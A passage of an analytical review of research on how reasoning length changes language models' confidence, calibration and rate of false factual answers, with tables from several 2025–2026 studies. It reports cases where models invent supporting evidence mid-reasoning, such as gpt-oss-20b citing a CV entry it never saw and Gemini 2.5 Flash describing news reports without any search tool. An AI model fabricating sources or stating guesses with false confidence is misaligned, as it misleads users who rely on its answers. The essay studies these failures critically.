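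| GPT-4o | 0.13 → 0.11 | 0.07 → 0.09 | 0.28 → 0.22 | 0.17 → 0.17 |

(The Brier scores are high enough that they probably add up the errors over all the options.)

Over all questions, reasoning improved the calibration of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, most likely because their accuracy rose by more than their confidence. But on the questions where the choice stayed the same, ECE increased in all seven models, by 15 points for the two Llama models and 2 for GPT-4o. Accuracy can't change on these questions, so the increase comes from confidence alone. These questions are not a random sample. An answer is more likely to be right when both methods choose it, and the immediate answers were better calibrated on this subset than overall. Some extra confidence would have been justified if the models had started out underconfident, but the higher ECE suggests that they were already overconfident.

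The larger rise for wrong answers may be partly a ceiling effect, so it doesn't necessarily show that reasoning favors errors. Models were generally more confident in their right answers to begin with, and confidence can't go above 100%. Suppose reasoning halves the distance to certainty for every answer. A right answer at 90% rises to 95%, and a wrong one at 70% rises to 85%. The wrong answer gains three times as many percentage points, although reasoning had the same proportional effect on both. Fu and colleagues can't rule this out because they compared raw probabilities.

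In that example the right answer still ranks above the wrong one, so sorting answers by confidence works as well as before. But a user who trusts any answer above a fixed cutoff, such as 80%, would now accept the wrong one. The rise can therefore cause harm even when there is a ceiling effect, but the ceiling effect means we need a measure of ranking to tell whether confidence has become less informative.

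The results by subject are more worrying for factual questions. Fu and colleagues report that in subjects that need little reasoning, such as history and moral disputes, accuracy barely changed and in many cases fell, while confidence in wrong answers rose substantially. The largest rises were mostly in science subjects, but the "global facts" category was also among the top ten. However, models taking MMLU never have to produce a fact from memory and have no option to abstain. None of the seven models tested is a reasoning model.

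### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) did measure ranking, testing vision-language models, which take an image as well as text, on four test sets. OK-VQA, the closest of the four to a closed-book test, asks questions that require knowledge beyond what the picture shows. MathVista has mathematical problems with figures, MMMU-Pro-Vision has expert-level questions, and Oxford-IIIT Pet asks for the breed of a cat or dog.

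Their main measure is the prediction rejection ratio, which tracks how the error rate among the remaining answers changes as a user discards answers one by one, starting with the least confident. A ratio of 1 means that the user always discards wrong answers first, 0 means that confidence is no better than discarding at random, and a negative ratio means it is worse. The table gives the ratio for the answer-token probability of Qwen3-VL-8B, with accuracy in brackets. The last column is for a separately trained reasoning version of the same base model.

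| Test set | Immediate answer | Prompted to reason | Reasoning-trained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 0.710 (79.3%) | 0.231 (76.2%) | 0.120 (77.2%) |
| OK-VQA | 0.525 (55.9%) | 0.241 (52.1%) | 0.110 (56.0%) |
| MMMU-Pro-Vision | 0.450 (38.1%) | 0.123 (46.0%) | 0.357 (56.6%) |
| MathVista | 0.432 (63.6%) | 0.219 (70.4%) | 0.011 (80.3%) |

On MathVista, the reasoning-trained version solves far more problems than the ordinary one, but its answer-token probability is almost useless for telling which of its answers are right. Welch and colleagues tested three other models with and without a prompt to reason, and the ratio fell with the prompt for every model on every test set. Calibration usually got worse too, with ECE rising in 13 of the 16 combinations of model and test set. Agreement among repeated samples mostly stayed steady or improved.

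On OK-VQA, all four models answered fewer questions correctly when prompted to reason, with the largest drop, 11 points, for InternVL3-9B. The worry for closed-book questions is that reasoning could likewise make confidence much less informative without producing more correct answers. But some of the OK-VQA errors may come from misreading the image rather than from gaps in knowledge.

These results partly answer the ceiling objection, because a rise that only pushed every answer toward 100% would not change how the answers rank by confidence, and here the ranking changed. On MathVista, Welch and colleagues also measured the probability of the model's eventual answer at each point in the trace, compared with its probability before any reasoning. The rise was almost the same for right and wrong answers. Fu and colleagues found a larger rise for wrong answers, but they compared the options the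 model chose under two prompts, which could differ, while Welch and colleagues followed one fixed answer. The rise did little to single out the right answers in either study.

### Repeated mentions, hidden answers and length

Welch and colleagues call the mechanism "implicit answer conditioning". If they are right, confidence should depend on how strongly the trace points to the answer. They measured this roughly by counting how often the final answer appears in the trace. Answers mentioned more often had a higher answer-token probability on every test set, even among wrong answers alone.

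A correlation like this could arise because an answer appears more often in a trace when the model has better grounds for it. So Welch and colleagues took 3,900 OK-VQA traces from Qwen3-VL-8B that contained the model's final answer, replaced every occurrence of that answer with a mask marker, and recomputed the answer's probability. As a control, they hid an equal number of randomly chosen tokens. They repeated the procedure on MathVista.

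| What precedes the answer | Rejection ratio, OK-VQA | Rejection ratio, MathVista |
|---|---|---|
| No trace | 0.498 | 0.522 |
| Full trace | 0.141 | 0.115 |
| Trace with the answer hidden | 0.475 | 0.200 |
| Trace with random tokens hidden | 0.210 | −0.032 |

On OK-VQA, hiding the answer in the reasoning trace returned the ranking almost to its level without reasoning, while hiding random tokens had little effect. A likely reason is that the model can no longer copy the answer and has to work it out again from the picture, the question and the rest of the trace. The answer's probability then depends on whether other answers would fit as well.

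The MathVista result is much weaker. Hiding the answer recovered only about a fifth of the loss, though random masking made things worse. Perhaps the rest of a calculation still reveals the answer. Hiding the 8 after "the sum is 12 and we subtract 4", for example, removes very little information. Welch and colleagues accept that a trace can lead to a conclusion without stating it, and that their intervention removes only the most explicit part of the effect. They also report the outcome as ranking scores, so the experiment doesn't show directly how far confidence in wrong answers fell.

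An extreme test of this effect used 200 MathVista problems. Qwen3-VL-8B reasoned and answered, then in each later round reasoned further and answered again with all its earlier reasoning and answers still in context. The first-round answers were appreciably uncertain, but after a single repetition their probability was close to 1. The model was repeating the previous answer in its context and did not become more accurate from round to round.

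Written reasoning raises the probability of an answer by converging on it, and length contributes at most by helping the trace converge. A short trace that goes straight to an answer and names it three times can raise the probability more than a long one that keeps changing direction. Welch and colleagues found that traces with more reasoning tokens went with *lower* confidence, after controlling for whether the answer was correct. If length itself produced the confidence, the correlation would be positive.

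The correlation compares different questions, however, so differences in difficulty could explain it. Some of the doubt that accompanies long traces is justified, since trace length alone distinguished wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.70 in the three models that Braun and colleagues tested. The correlation therefore rules out a simple rule that longer reasoning means higher confidence, but it doesn't show what happens when the same model writes more about the same question. More text can affect confidence indirectly. When Zhao and colleagues increased the reasoning budget, wrong answers to closed-book questions appeared earlier in the trace and recurred more often, and in the experiments on images, repeated mentions were associated with high confidence.

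Hiremath and Hiremath offer a theoretical argument that confidence should grow with the reasoning budget. They assume that a reasoning trace keeps its first hypothesis throughout. Later text is more likely to support that hypothesis, so the trace looks increasingly consistent, and stated confidence rises with consistency. Accuracy stays the same because the first hypothesis already determined the answer. This is a clear account of how length could do harm, but the conclusion depends heavily on the assumptions. If each new sentence has an 80% chance of supporting the first hypothesis, the expected share of supporting sentences is 80% after ten sentences or a thousand, so confidence need not grow. The conclusion follows only if supporting sentences make further support more likely, or if the model's confidence depends on the number of supporting sentences rather than their share.

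Traces also differ in whether they commit to one path. *How Language Models Fail* (2026) describes failures with a "commitment point", the place in a trace where signs of uncertainty best predict an error. After that point, the path is set and the remaining uncertainty is mostly noise. Other failures have no such point, and signs of uncertainty predict the error better as more of the trace is included, right up to the end.

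### The answer a model favors before it reasons

The sum over traces takes the weights $p(r \mid x)$ as given, so it doesn't explain why 40% of the traces in the invented example settled on A. In *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wan, Jia and Li (2025) studied where these weights come from. They split reasoning into two stages, from the question to the trace and from the trace to the answer, and asked whether a model's initial preference affects each one. They measured this preference by the probabilities the model gives the options of a multiple-choice question when it answers immediately. A preference is strong if most of the probability is on one option.

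In the first stage, when a model's initial preference was strong, it wrote shorter traces that concentrated on explaining the answer they reached, gave fewer reasons against the alternatives, and more often supported the option the model had preferred from the start. This pattern was clear mainly in Mistral-7B on commonsense questions.

Much of this could be harmless, since an easy question should produce a short trace and an unchanged answer. But Wan and colleagues also sorted the questions by how strongly the model initially favored a wrong option over the right one, and found that when it was confidently wrong, it tended to stay wrong after reasoning. For such a question, perhaps 95% of traces end on the same wrong answer, so those traces carry most of the weight in the sum. Sampling more traces would then make the model look reliable.

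In the second stage, Wan and colleagues gave one model a trace written by another. They chose cases where the trace contained enough information to answer the question but supported a different option from the one the reading model preferred. The reading model chose the option the trace supported in 38% to 51% of cases when its own preference was strong, depending on the model and test set, and in 57% to 83% when its preference was weak.

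This limits the effect of answer conditioning. The invented example assumed that any trace fixes the answer's probability at 0.99, but $p(a \mid x, r)$ depends on the question as well as the trace. In an example from Fu and colleagues, a model also departed from its trace. Asked which of four options is *not* a symptom of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, the model wrote that bradycardia (a slow heartbeat) is a symptom, then correctly chose bradycardia anyway. It was about 10 points more confident in that answer than it was without the reasoning, even though the reasoning contradicted it. This is one hand-picked case, but the rise can't have come from the trace pointing to the answer.

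Reasoning can also help less when a model has to recall the relevant facts itself. Wan and colleagues tested three small models on yes-or-no questions that depend on background facts, with and without those facts in the prompt. Reasoning improved Mistral-7B's accuracy by 7.4 points with the facts and by 3.5 points without them. Llama3-8B showed a similar difference, but OLMo2-7B did not. None of the three writes the long, self-correcting traces of a reasoning model, which might abandon a first preference more often.

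### How far the human parallel goes

Fu and colleagues cite Koehler and compare their own result to the human finding that "explaining is believing". The best evidence for the comparison comes from Wan and colleagues' first stage, where a model with a strong initial preference mostly writes in support of one option, much as the people Koehler describes focus on the hypothesis they are explaining.

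The likeness is weaker for the probability itself. A person who explains why a patient might join the Peace Corps then judges how likely that event is, whereas answer-token probability is a prediction about text. After "so the answer must be 2005", a probability of 0.99 for "2005" is accurate because the model will write 2005 about 99% of the time. It is a mistake to read that number as the chance that Mylopoulos became a fellow in 2005.

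Carroll and other psychologists also assigned the claim, so any difference between groups came from the exercise. In most of the model studies, the model picks its own answer, and whatever made it pick that answer may also have made it confident. Wan and colleagues came closer to assigning a claim by exchanging traces, but the models often resisted. People in the psychiatric experiments had little reason to resist because they had no settled view about the patient beforehand.

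The masking result is closer to the availability account and to the rehearsal effect in Sieck and colleagues' experiments. A model that has named an answer several times can likewise reproduce it easily, even if the surrounding sentences contain no argument. The model also differs from Koehler's explainers, who should become less sure when they try just as seriously to explain a rival claim. If a model discusses A, B and C at equal length, finds something to say for each and ends with "on balance, A", the next word is still almost certain to be A.

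## How longer reasoning turns abstention into a false answer

Most real questions allow "I don't know" as a reply, unlike the multiple-choice questions on MMLU. A model that would have abstained after a short reasoning trace may answer after a long one, and if it never learned the fact, its answer will usually be false.

Zhao and colleagues tested this on 14 reasoning models without search or other tools. They used 800 questions from SimpleQA, 600 from FACTS Parametric, which reflects what people want to know in practice (the highest hockey stadium in India, for example), and all 824 from FRAMES, where the model has to combine several facts, such as the year Pablo Picasso died and which Pink Floyd album came out that year.

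Twelve of the models received the same prompt as gpt-oss-20b in the Mylopoulos example. GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 abstained on more than 80% of questions with this prompt, so the researchers removed the invitation to abstain for those two models. GPT-4o-mini then compared each response with a reference answer and marked it correct, incorrect or not attempted. It disagreed with human annotators on two of 300 randomly selected cases.

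### More reasoning and more false answers

Extra reasoning did little for accuracy. At its highest effort level, o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens as at its lowest, but it answered about the same share of questions correctly. The two Gemini 2.5 models did gain more than 6 points on SimpleQA when their reasoning budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, mostly because the smaller budget often ran out before they had finished reasoning.

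False answers changed much more. The table gives the change on SimpleQA in percentage points of all questions:

| Model | Increase in reasoning | False answers |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | more than 8 times as long | up 25 |
| GPT-5 mini | about 300 to 3,300 tokens | up more than 15 |
| o3-mini | more than 8 times as long | up 12 |
| GPT-5 | more than 8 times as long | up 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | budget of 256 to 2,048 tokens | up more than 5 |
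| Grok-3 mini | low to high effort | down 4.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | about 530 to 1,580 tokens | down more than 12 |

Zhao and colleagues examined the questions that a model answered falsely at the higher reasoning level but not at the lower one. For gpt-oss-20b on SimpleQA, 95.0% of these were questions on which it had abstained at the lower level, and the share was over 85% on the other two question sets. Grok-3 mini and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B gave fewer false answers at the higher level, mostly because they abstained instead. Of the SimpleQA questions that Grok-3 mini stopped answering falsely, it abstained on 93.1% and answered the rest correctly. For R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the share that became abstentions was 88.8%.

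The 95.0% figure doesn't show that longer reasoning is more likely to change an abstention into a false answer than to change a right answer into one. A new false answer can only replace an abstention or a right answer, and a small model gives few right answers. Suppose it abstains on 70 of 100 questions at low effort and gets 5 right. If longer reasoning turned both into false answers at the same rate, 93% of the new false answers would still come from abstentions. The net rise of 25 points is stronger evidence, because random changes between two runs would go in both directions and roughly cancel.

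The prompt also matters. Without an invitation to abstain, Qwen3-8B gave false answers to more than 90% of SimpleQA questions, compared with 30.0% with the invitation and natural-length reasoning. Its accuracy with the invitation was only 3.3%, so nearly all the answers it withheld would have been wrong. Longer reasoning can turn abstentions into false answers only if the model abstains in the first place, so the effect is mainly a risk for people who ask a model to admit ignorance and assume that it will.

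All 14 models date from 2025, and the size of the effect in newer ones could be quite different.

### Answer rate and error rate

The share of questions that get a false answer is the answer rate times the error rate among answers, and answering more questions can raise that error rate. Suppose a model gets 20 of 100 questions right however long it reasons. If it answers 40 questions, 20 of its answers are false, an error rate of 50%. If longer reasoning leads it to answer 60, 40 are false, an error rate of 67%. The error rate can rise this way even if the original 40 answers are no worse, because all 20 added answers are wrong.

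A summary score can hide this change. Zhao and colleagues also report an F-score, the harmonic mean of accuracy over all questions and accuracy among the questions attempted. It simplifies to

$$F = \frac{2 \times \text{accuracy}}{1 + \text{answer rate}}$$

In the example, the F-score falls from 0.29 to 0.25 while the number of false answers doubles. GPT-5's actual F-score on SimpleQA stayed around 52% as its reasoning grew tenfold, but its false answers rose by 9 points.

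The two factors also help to explain why models react so differently when reasoning is switched on at all. The next table, calculated from the same study's SimpleQA results, compares little or no reasoning with a fairly short trace:

| Model | Answer rate | Error rate among answers | False answers, share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 44.6% → 56.3% | 54.9% → 26.5% | 24.5% → 14.9% |
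| GPT-5 mini | 97.4% → 62.7% | 84.6% → 64.8% | 82.4% → 40.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41.7% → 70.5% | 69.8% → 68.2% | 29.1% → 48.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.5% → 72.2% | 62.0% → 64.1% | 37.5% → 46.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.9% → 33.3% | 95.3% → 90.1% | 77.1% → 30.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 52.6% → 36.5% | 92.4% → 90.7% | 48.6% → 33.1% |

Reasoning helped GPT-5, which answered more questions and was wrong much less often when it did. The two Qwen models mainly answered fewer questions, and their answers were hardly more accurate. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered many more questions, but its answers were about as unreliable as before. For every 100 questions, it gave about 10 more right answers and 19 more false ones.

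Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm a false answer does. If it does as much harm as a right answer does good, Gemini's extra answers do more harm than good, because only about a third of them are right. But they improve the score on a benchmark that counts only right answers. Zhao and colleagues cite an argument by Kalai and others (2025) that this kind of scoring encourages models to guess, and recommend publishing accuracy, false answers and abstentions together.

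### Two tests without the same rise

In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) asked models about concepts that don't exist. They recombined parts of real names and terms into more than 62,000 new ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "Battle for Wagner", and kept only those with no match in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. Any specific information a model gives about such a concept is fabricated, so no reference answer is needed. The results are probably informative about obscure real facts too, because across 64 combinations of model, question type and data, abstention on invented concepts correlated at 0.78 with abstention on rare real ones, but at only 0.31 with abstention on common ones.

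The two reasoning models in the study, gpt-oss-20b and a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, fabricated more than most of the ordinary models. But gpt-oss-20b, whose false answers rose by 25 points on SimpleQA, had a lower fabrication rate for every type of question here when it went from low to medium effort.

The fall is hard to interpret because many medium-effort responses never finished. They hit the token limit, and Jung and Gonen counted only completed responses:

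| Question about invented terms | Fabricated, low effort | Fabricated, medium effort | Finished at medium effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it exist? | 4.1% | 2.4% | 97.9% |
| What does it mean? | 54.8% | 41.0% | 80.5% |
| When did it originate? | 55.0% | 30.5% | 51.0% |
| Where did it originate? | 72.7% | 43.9% | 24.5% |

Of the questions about place, 11% got a fabricated answer and 75% got no finished response. If all the unfinished responses would have ended in a fabrication, the true rate would be 86%, higher than at low effort. The same worst-case calculation for all eight combinations of question type and concept type shows a clear improvement in only one, the meaning of invented terms. The missing responses may contain far fewer fabrications than this assumes. At high effort, so few responses finished that Jung and Gonen reported no fabrication rates.

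Even if the fall is real, the two studies don't necessarily conflict. Jung and Gonen didn't invite the models to abstain, and at low reasoning effort gpt-oss-20b already fabricated answers to more than half of the questions that presupposed a term's existence. That left fewer abstentions for longer reasoning to turn into false answers. These questions also contain a mistake that reasoning might uncover. A model that thinks longer about "Battle for Wagner" may notice that it knows of no such battle, but a question about when a real computer scientist received a real award contains no such mistake.

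Jung and Gonen also read 64 responses that counted as abstentions and found that 17% contained false information about something else. One model correctly doubted a "Delta Air train crash" but then described an incident involving a Delta plane and a derailed train, which also appears to be fictitious.

*HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) compares reasoning levels more cleanly, but it tests something further from stored knowledge. The researchers gave models complete or partial descriptions of small artificial worlds, chess positions and records of work in a computer terminal, then asked about what the models had been shown. In the artificial worlds, the overall error rate of GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, stayed between 4.8% and 5.0% from no reasoning to high effort. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 7.2% without reasoning to 8.1% at the maximum. Most of that increase came from questions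 about cause and effect, where errors rose from 19.7% to 27.1%.

The terminal questions are more relevant here because some of them test whether a model recognizes that it can't tell from the record. Accuracy was as follows:

| Reasoning level | GPT-5.5, all questions | GPT-5.5, insufficient evidence | Sonnet 4.6, all questions | Sonnet 4.6, insufficient evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4% | 80.8% | 79.2% | 58.7% |
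| Low | 94.9% | 77.9% | 80.3% | 64.4% |
| Medium | 94.1% | 76.9% | 82.2% | 63.5% |
| High | 96.6% | 84.3% | 83.9% | 61.5% |
| Highest | 95.3% | 78.6% | 86.2% | 64.4% |

Liu and colleagues suggest that reasoning interferes with abstention in particular, but the GPT-5.5 figures are weak evidence for this. This category has only a little over a hundred questions, so the drop from 80.8% to 77.9% is about three questions, and Sonnet 4.6 did better at every level of reasoning than with none. The table does show that both models improved overall but remained poor at recognizing missing evidence.

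### Whether the traces show confirmation bias

Zhao and colleagues also suggest that models give more answers after longer reasoning because it leads to confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes. They argue that the model invents details to support an early guess. If they are right, this would resemble what Koehler described in people, with the early guess as the focal hypothesis.

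The full Mylopoulos trace fits that description. gpt-oss-20b starts with 2008 and 2004, moves to 2005, and then writes that it recalls an entry in his CV and a list of that year's fellows, neither of which it could look up. It also writes that AAAI began naming fellows in 2001, which must be false because Mylopoulos became one in 1993. This error may have done more damage than the invented CV entry because it rules out the right answer, and every year the model considers afterwards lies between 2003 and 2014. The trace moves unevenly from "maybe" to "fairly sure", and expressions of doubt return several times, including once after the model has settled on 2005.

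In another trace, gpt-oss-20b had to name the main villain of a game released ten years before *Tiny Tina's Wonderlands* by the same developer. The model assumed the wrong release year, chose the wrong game, and made up a villain and supporting text "from Wikipedia". At one point it mentioned the right game and the right years, 2012 and 2022, but dismissed them with the remark that 2022 "is not 10 years prior".

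Gemini 2.5 Flash invented evidence even more plainly. When asked for the amount of Jeffrey Epstein's bond in July 2006, it abstained with a budget of 256 tokens. With 512, the summary of its reasoning described several news organizations as all reporting $2 million, though the model had no search tool. The correct amount was $3,000.

These are case studies, so they don't establish how often this happens or whether the invented details caused the model to answer. It might have answered anyway and produced the details along the way.

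Zhao and colleagues' main measurement is where in the trace the false final answer first appears. On SimpleQA, this point moved from 45.7% of the way through at low effort to 17.2% at high effort, and on FRAMES it moved from 68.2% to 26.3%. They interpret this as the model settling on its answer earlier.

But those are relative positions, and the traces at high effort were more than eight times as long. Take a low-effort trace of 200 tokens, where 45.7% of the way through is token 91. If the answer came at token 91 of a 1,600-token trace, it would be under 6% of the way through. The reported 17.2% corresponds to about token 275. Counted in tokens, then, the false answer seems to have appeared *later* at high effort, by a factor of roughly three. (The factor is rough because the two averages cover different questions and the lengths here are only illustrative.)

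The researchers also found that false answers recur more often in longer traces, but a trace eight times as long would contain more repeats even if the model mentioned its answer at a constant rate. The same measurements for right answers would help. If those answers also appear early and recur often, the pattern is just how these models write and has little to do with bias.

Longer reasoning could also produce more false answers simply by giving the model more chances to decide that it is sure enough to answer. In the long traces, gpt-oss-20b checks this repeatedly. If each check had a 10% chance of leading it to answer a question about a fact it doesn't know, it would have answered 27% of the time after 3 checks and 88% after 20, even though the chance per check stayed the same. Confirmation bias predicts that this chance would grow from one check to the next. Researchers could test whether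 it does by stopping traces at successive checks and asking for an answer each time.

### What a fixed model can't gain by reasoning longer

A birthday doesn't follow from anything else about a person, so a model either learned it in training or has to guess. Zhao and colleagues use such arbitrary facts to work out the most that extra computation could achieve. Their proof relies on mutual information, $I(A;B)$, the amount by which learning $B$ reduces uncertainty about $A$. This amount is zero if $B$ reveals nothing about $A$.

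Let $A$ be the right answer to a question $c$, $\hat{p}$ the trained model, $T$ everything the model generates while working on the question, and $\hat{R}$ its final answer. The truth can affect the final answer only through what the model absorbed in training:

$$A \to \hat{p} \to T \to \hat{R}$$

The data-processing inequality is a standard result that no step in a chain like this can add information about its starting point. So

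$$I(A;\hat{R} \mid c) \;\leq\; I(A;T \mid c) \;\leq\; I(A;\hat{p} \mid c)$$

A longer trace is just a longer $T$. It can bring out information that the model already holds, but it can't create any.

Fano's inequality converts this limit on information into a minimum failure rate. If $S$ stands for the stored information, the last term above, and there are $m$ equally likely candidate answers, then

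$$\text{failure rate} \;\geq\; 1 - \frac{S + \log 2}{\log m}$$

For a birthday with 365 options and no stored information, the right-hand side is

$$1 - \frac{0 + \log 2}{\log 365} \approx 1 - \frac{0.693}{5.900} \approx 0.883$$

By Fano's inequality, the model must fail on at least 88% of such questions, however long it reasons. Its actual error rate is 99.7%, because an answer unrelated to the person's birthday matches it one time in 365. The inequality gives a looser bound because it covers every way a model might have partial information. If the model had learned the month but not the day, the inequality would allow an accuracy of up to 54%, while the best guess would be right only about 3% of the time.

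This bound counts abstentions as failures. To get a minimum for false answers, we subtract the same fraction from the answer rate:

$$\text{false answers} \;\geq\; \text{answer rate} - \frac{S + \log 2}{\log m}$$

If a model has no information about the birthdays and answers 60% of the questions, it gives false answers to at least 48% of all the questions by this formula, and to 59.8% by the exact calculation. If it always abstains, it gives none. The theorem explains why additional answers would be wrong, but it doesn't predict that longer reasoning will produce more of them. Zhao and colleagues say this too, and they report the higher answer rate as an observation.

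The bound is also much weaker for questions with one very likely answer, where a guess often succeeds, and a search tool raises it by bringing in outside information. But the biggest limitation is that nobody knows in advance how much a model has stored about a given question. If the model has stored the fact but fails to retrieve it, the bound may be far above its current accuracy.

### Recalling facts that a model has stored

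Models seem to have stored many more facts than they can readily state. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it without reasoning when given the passage that leads up to it. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it, two of them in reverse. For example, a model might be able to say where Oasis played their first concert but not which famous band played its first concert at the Boardwalk club.

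The most advanced models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but could not recall 25% to 33% without reasoning. Across models, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that could not be recalled directly. This seriously challenges any general claim that reasoning can't help with factual questions. The birthday calculation assumes that the model has not stored the fact, but the largest models rarely lack facts from Wikipedia.

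Calderon and colleagues' method can't show how often reasoning turns an abstention into a wrong answer, because they scored each question by the share of right answers among right and wrong ones, leaving abstentions out. A model that abstained on seven attempts and guessed right on the eighth would get a perfect score. They also found some facts that a model got right with reasoning but had apparently not stored. These were less common, and they warn that relying on such answers may encourage hallucination, since some could be educated guesses.

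In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied how reasoning helps a model recall facts that don't take multiple steps to work out. They switched reasoning on and off in Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, and counted how often at least one of up to 100 sampled answers was right. Reasoning improved this score for all three models on both question sets, in some cases nearly doubling it. The gains were no larger for questions labeled complex than for simple ones.

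Part of the benefit of reasoning doesn't depend on its content. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the words "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions, a set of simple questions built from templates. Writing the phrase only once helped less, so the model was apparently using the extra tokens to compute. On SimpleQA, results improved with more filler up to about 2,000 tokens, then worsened as the filler grew to 16,000.

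The other reason is that recalling related facts helps the model recall the right one. Gekhman and colleagues had a model extract the facts mentioned in each reasoning trace, and removed any statement that gave the answer away. When they gave this short list to the same model with reasoning off, it recovered most of the benefit of reasoning. They call this factual priming, by analogy with how one idea helps people recall related ones.

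The model has to supply the related facts itself. The researchers checked these facts with a search-enabled model and found that traces containing invented facts were substantially more likely to end in a false answer. gpt-oss-20b's claim that the first AAAI fellows dated from 2001 would be a typical example of failed priming.

This result conflicts less with Zhao and colleagues' findings than it appears to. Gekhman and colleagues compared reasoning with no reasoning, and GPT-5's accuracy on SimpleQA also doubled in that comparison. The extra false answers came when models went from a moderate amount of reasoning to a lot. The measures also differ. Taking the best of 100 attempts rewards wide guessing, so a model that guessed birthdays at random would get the right one at least once 24% of the time. An improvement on that measure shows that a model can reach more right answers, but not that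 it can tell them from wrong ones or knows when to abstain.

### Losing facts that a model knows

Reasoning can also spoil an answer that the model had right. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, gave the same trivia questions to Qwen3 models of five sizes with reasoning off and then on. The last column is calculated from their figures:

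| Parameters | Wrong → right, share of all questions | Right → wrong, share of all questions | Share of right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 12.3% | 5.4% | 22% |
| 4 billion | 12.2% | 5.8% | 15% |
| 8 billion | 11.7% | 7.5% | 14% |
| 14 billion | 10.5% | 6.8% | 11% |
| 32 billion | 10.2% | 6.3% | 10% |

Reasoning gained more correct answers than it lost at every model size, so switching it off would be a poor remedy. Some of the losses are probably noise, since a model that samples its words will change a few answers between two runs in the same mode. Even so, the largest model lost about one in ten of the answers it had right without reasoning.

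The lost answers don't look much like confirmation bias. Wang and colleagues often found phrases such as "But wait", "Hmm, not sure" and "but I'm getting confused" in the traces. If a model's first idea was the answer it gave without reasoning, sticking to that idea would have kept the answer. So extra reasoning may make a model more committed to a wrong guess on one question and lead it to abandon a right answer on another. The outcome may depend on how strong the model's initial preference is. In Wan and colleagues' experiments, models mostly kept strong initial preferences and were easier to move from weak ones.

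In *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined errors inside the model's reasoning trace. They gave 2,500 questions to two versions of Qwen3-4B and had a much larger model find the faulty step behind each wrong answer. If the step contained a false factual statement, the larger model turned it into a separate question. In nearly 70% of the cases with a hallucination, the small model got the fact right when asked about it alone. Hu and colleagues conclude that the surrounding text had misled it.

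The 70% figure calls for some caution because the questions come from a dataset that the researchers also use for training in mathematics, so the "facts" may be rather different from dates and names. Rewriting a step as a clear question can also make it easier, and a model that knows something only half the time will often get it right on a second try. The analysis covers only problems that ended in a wrong answer, so it doesn't measure how often reasoning makes a model get a known fact wrong overall.

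The idea is older than reasoning models. In 2023, Muru Zhang and colleagues described "hallucination snowballing" in the chatbots of the time, which would give a wrong answer and then justify it with further false claims, many of which they could recognize as false when asked separately. Those chatbots typically answered first and explained afterwards. A reasoning model writes most of its explanation before the final answer, which gives it a chance to catch a false claim before the user sees it. The trivia results suggest that it catches errors fairly often but also changes some answers that were right.

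## What models say about their own confidence as reasoning lengthens

Most people who use a language model never see its answer-token probabilities, but they can ask how sure it is. The number it gives may reflect the certainty at the end of its reasoning trace or the doubts earlier in it, and gpt-oss-20b's trace about John Mylopoulos contained plenty of both. Unlike answer-token probability, which has a built-in tendency to rise after reasoning, stated confidence could rise or fall.

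Four studies from 2025 seem to disagree about how reasoning affects models' confidence, but much of the disagreement comes from differences in what they compared. Two concluded that more reasoning makes models more overconfident, a third that reasoning models express their confidence better than non-reasoning models, and a fourth that longer reasoning traces are associated with lower confidence.

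### Raising the effort on the same questions

Mei and colleagues asked models to answer five sets of questions and rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. They varied the depth of reasoning for two models, running o3-mini at low, medium and high effort and giving Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet token budgets chosen to match. The abstract describes the models as "even more overconfident with deeper reasoning", but calibration improved on average across the question sets.

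The results behind the average vary widely by dataset. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8 points and lowered ECE by 5.5. On StrategyQA, where accuracy was already fairly high, neither changed much. On SimpleQA, the closed-book set, accuracy rose slightly and ECE rose by much more.

Deeper reasoning seems to have raised stated confidence on both GPQA and SimpleQA, but calibration improved on GPQA because accuracy rose even more. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its ECE equals its mean confidence minus its accuracy. The 10.8-point gain in accuracy on GPQA would then have cut ECE by 10.8 points if stated confidence had stayed the same. ECE fell by only 5.5 points, so stated confidence probably rose by about 5 points.

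Mei and colleagues also looked at the questions a model got wrong at every level of effort. On these questions, ECE rose by 7 points for o3-mini and by 2 points for Claude between low and high effort. ECE has a simple meaning here, because accuracy is zero in every group:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|0 - \mathrm{conf}_b\bigr| = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} c_j$$

That is just the mean stated confidence, so o3-mini became 7 points more confident, on average, in answers that were wrong throughout. This is the most direct evidence in these studies that longer reasoning makes models more confident in fabricated facts, since the questions stay the same and no abstentions turn into guesses.

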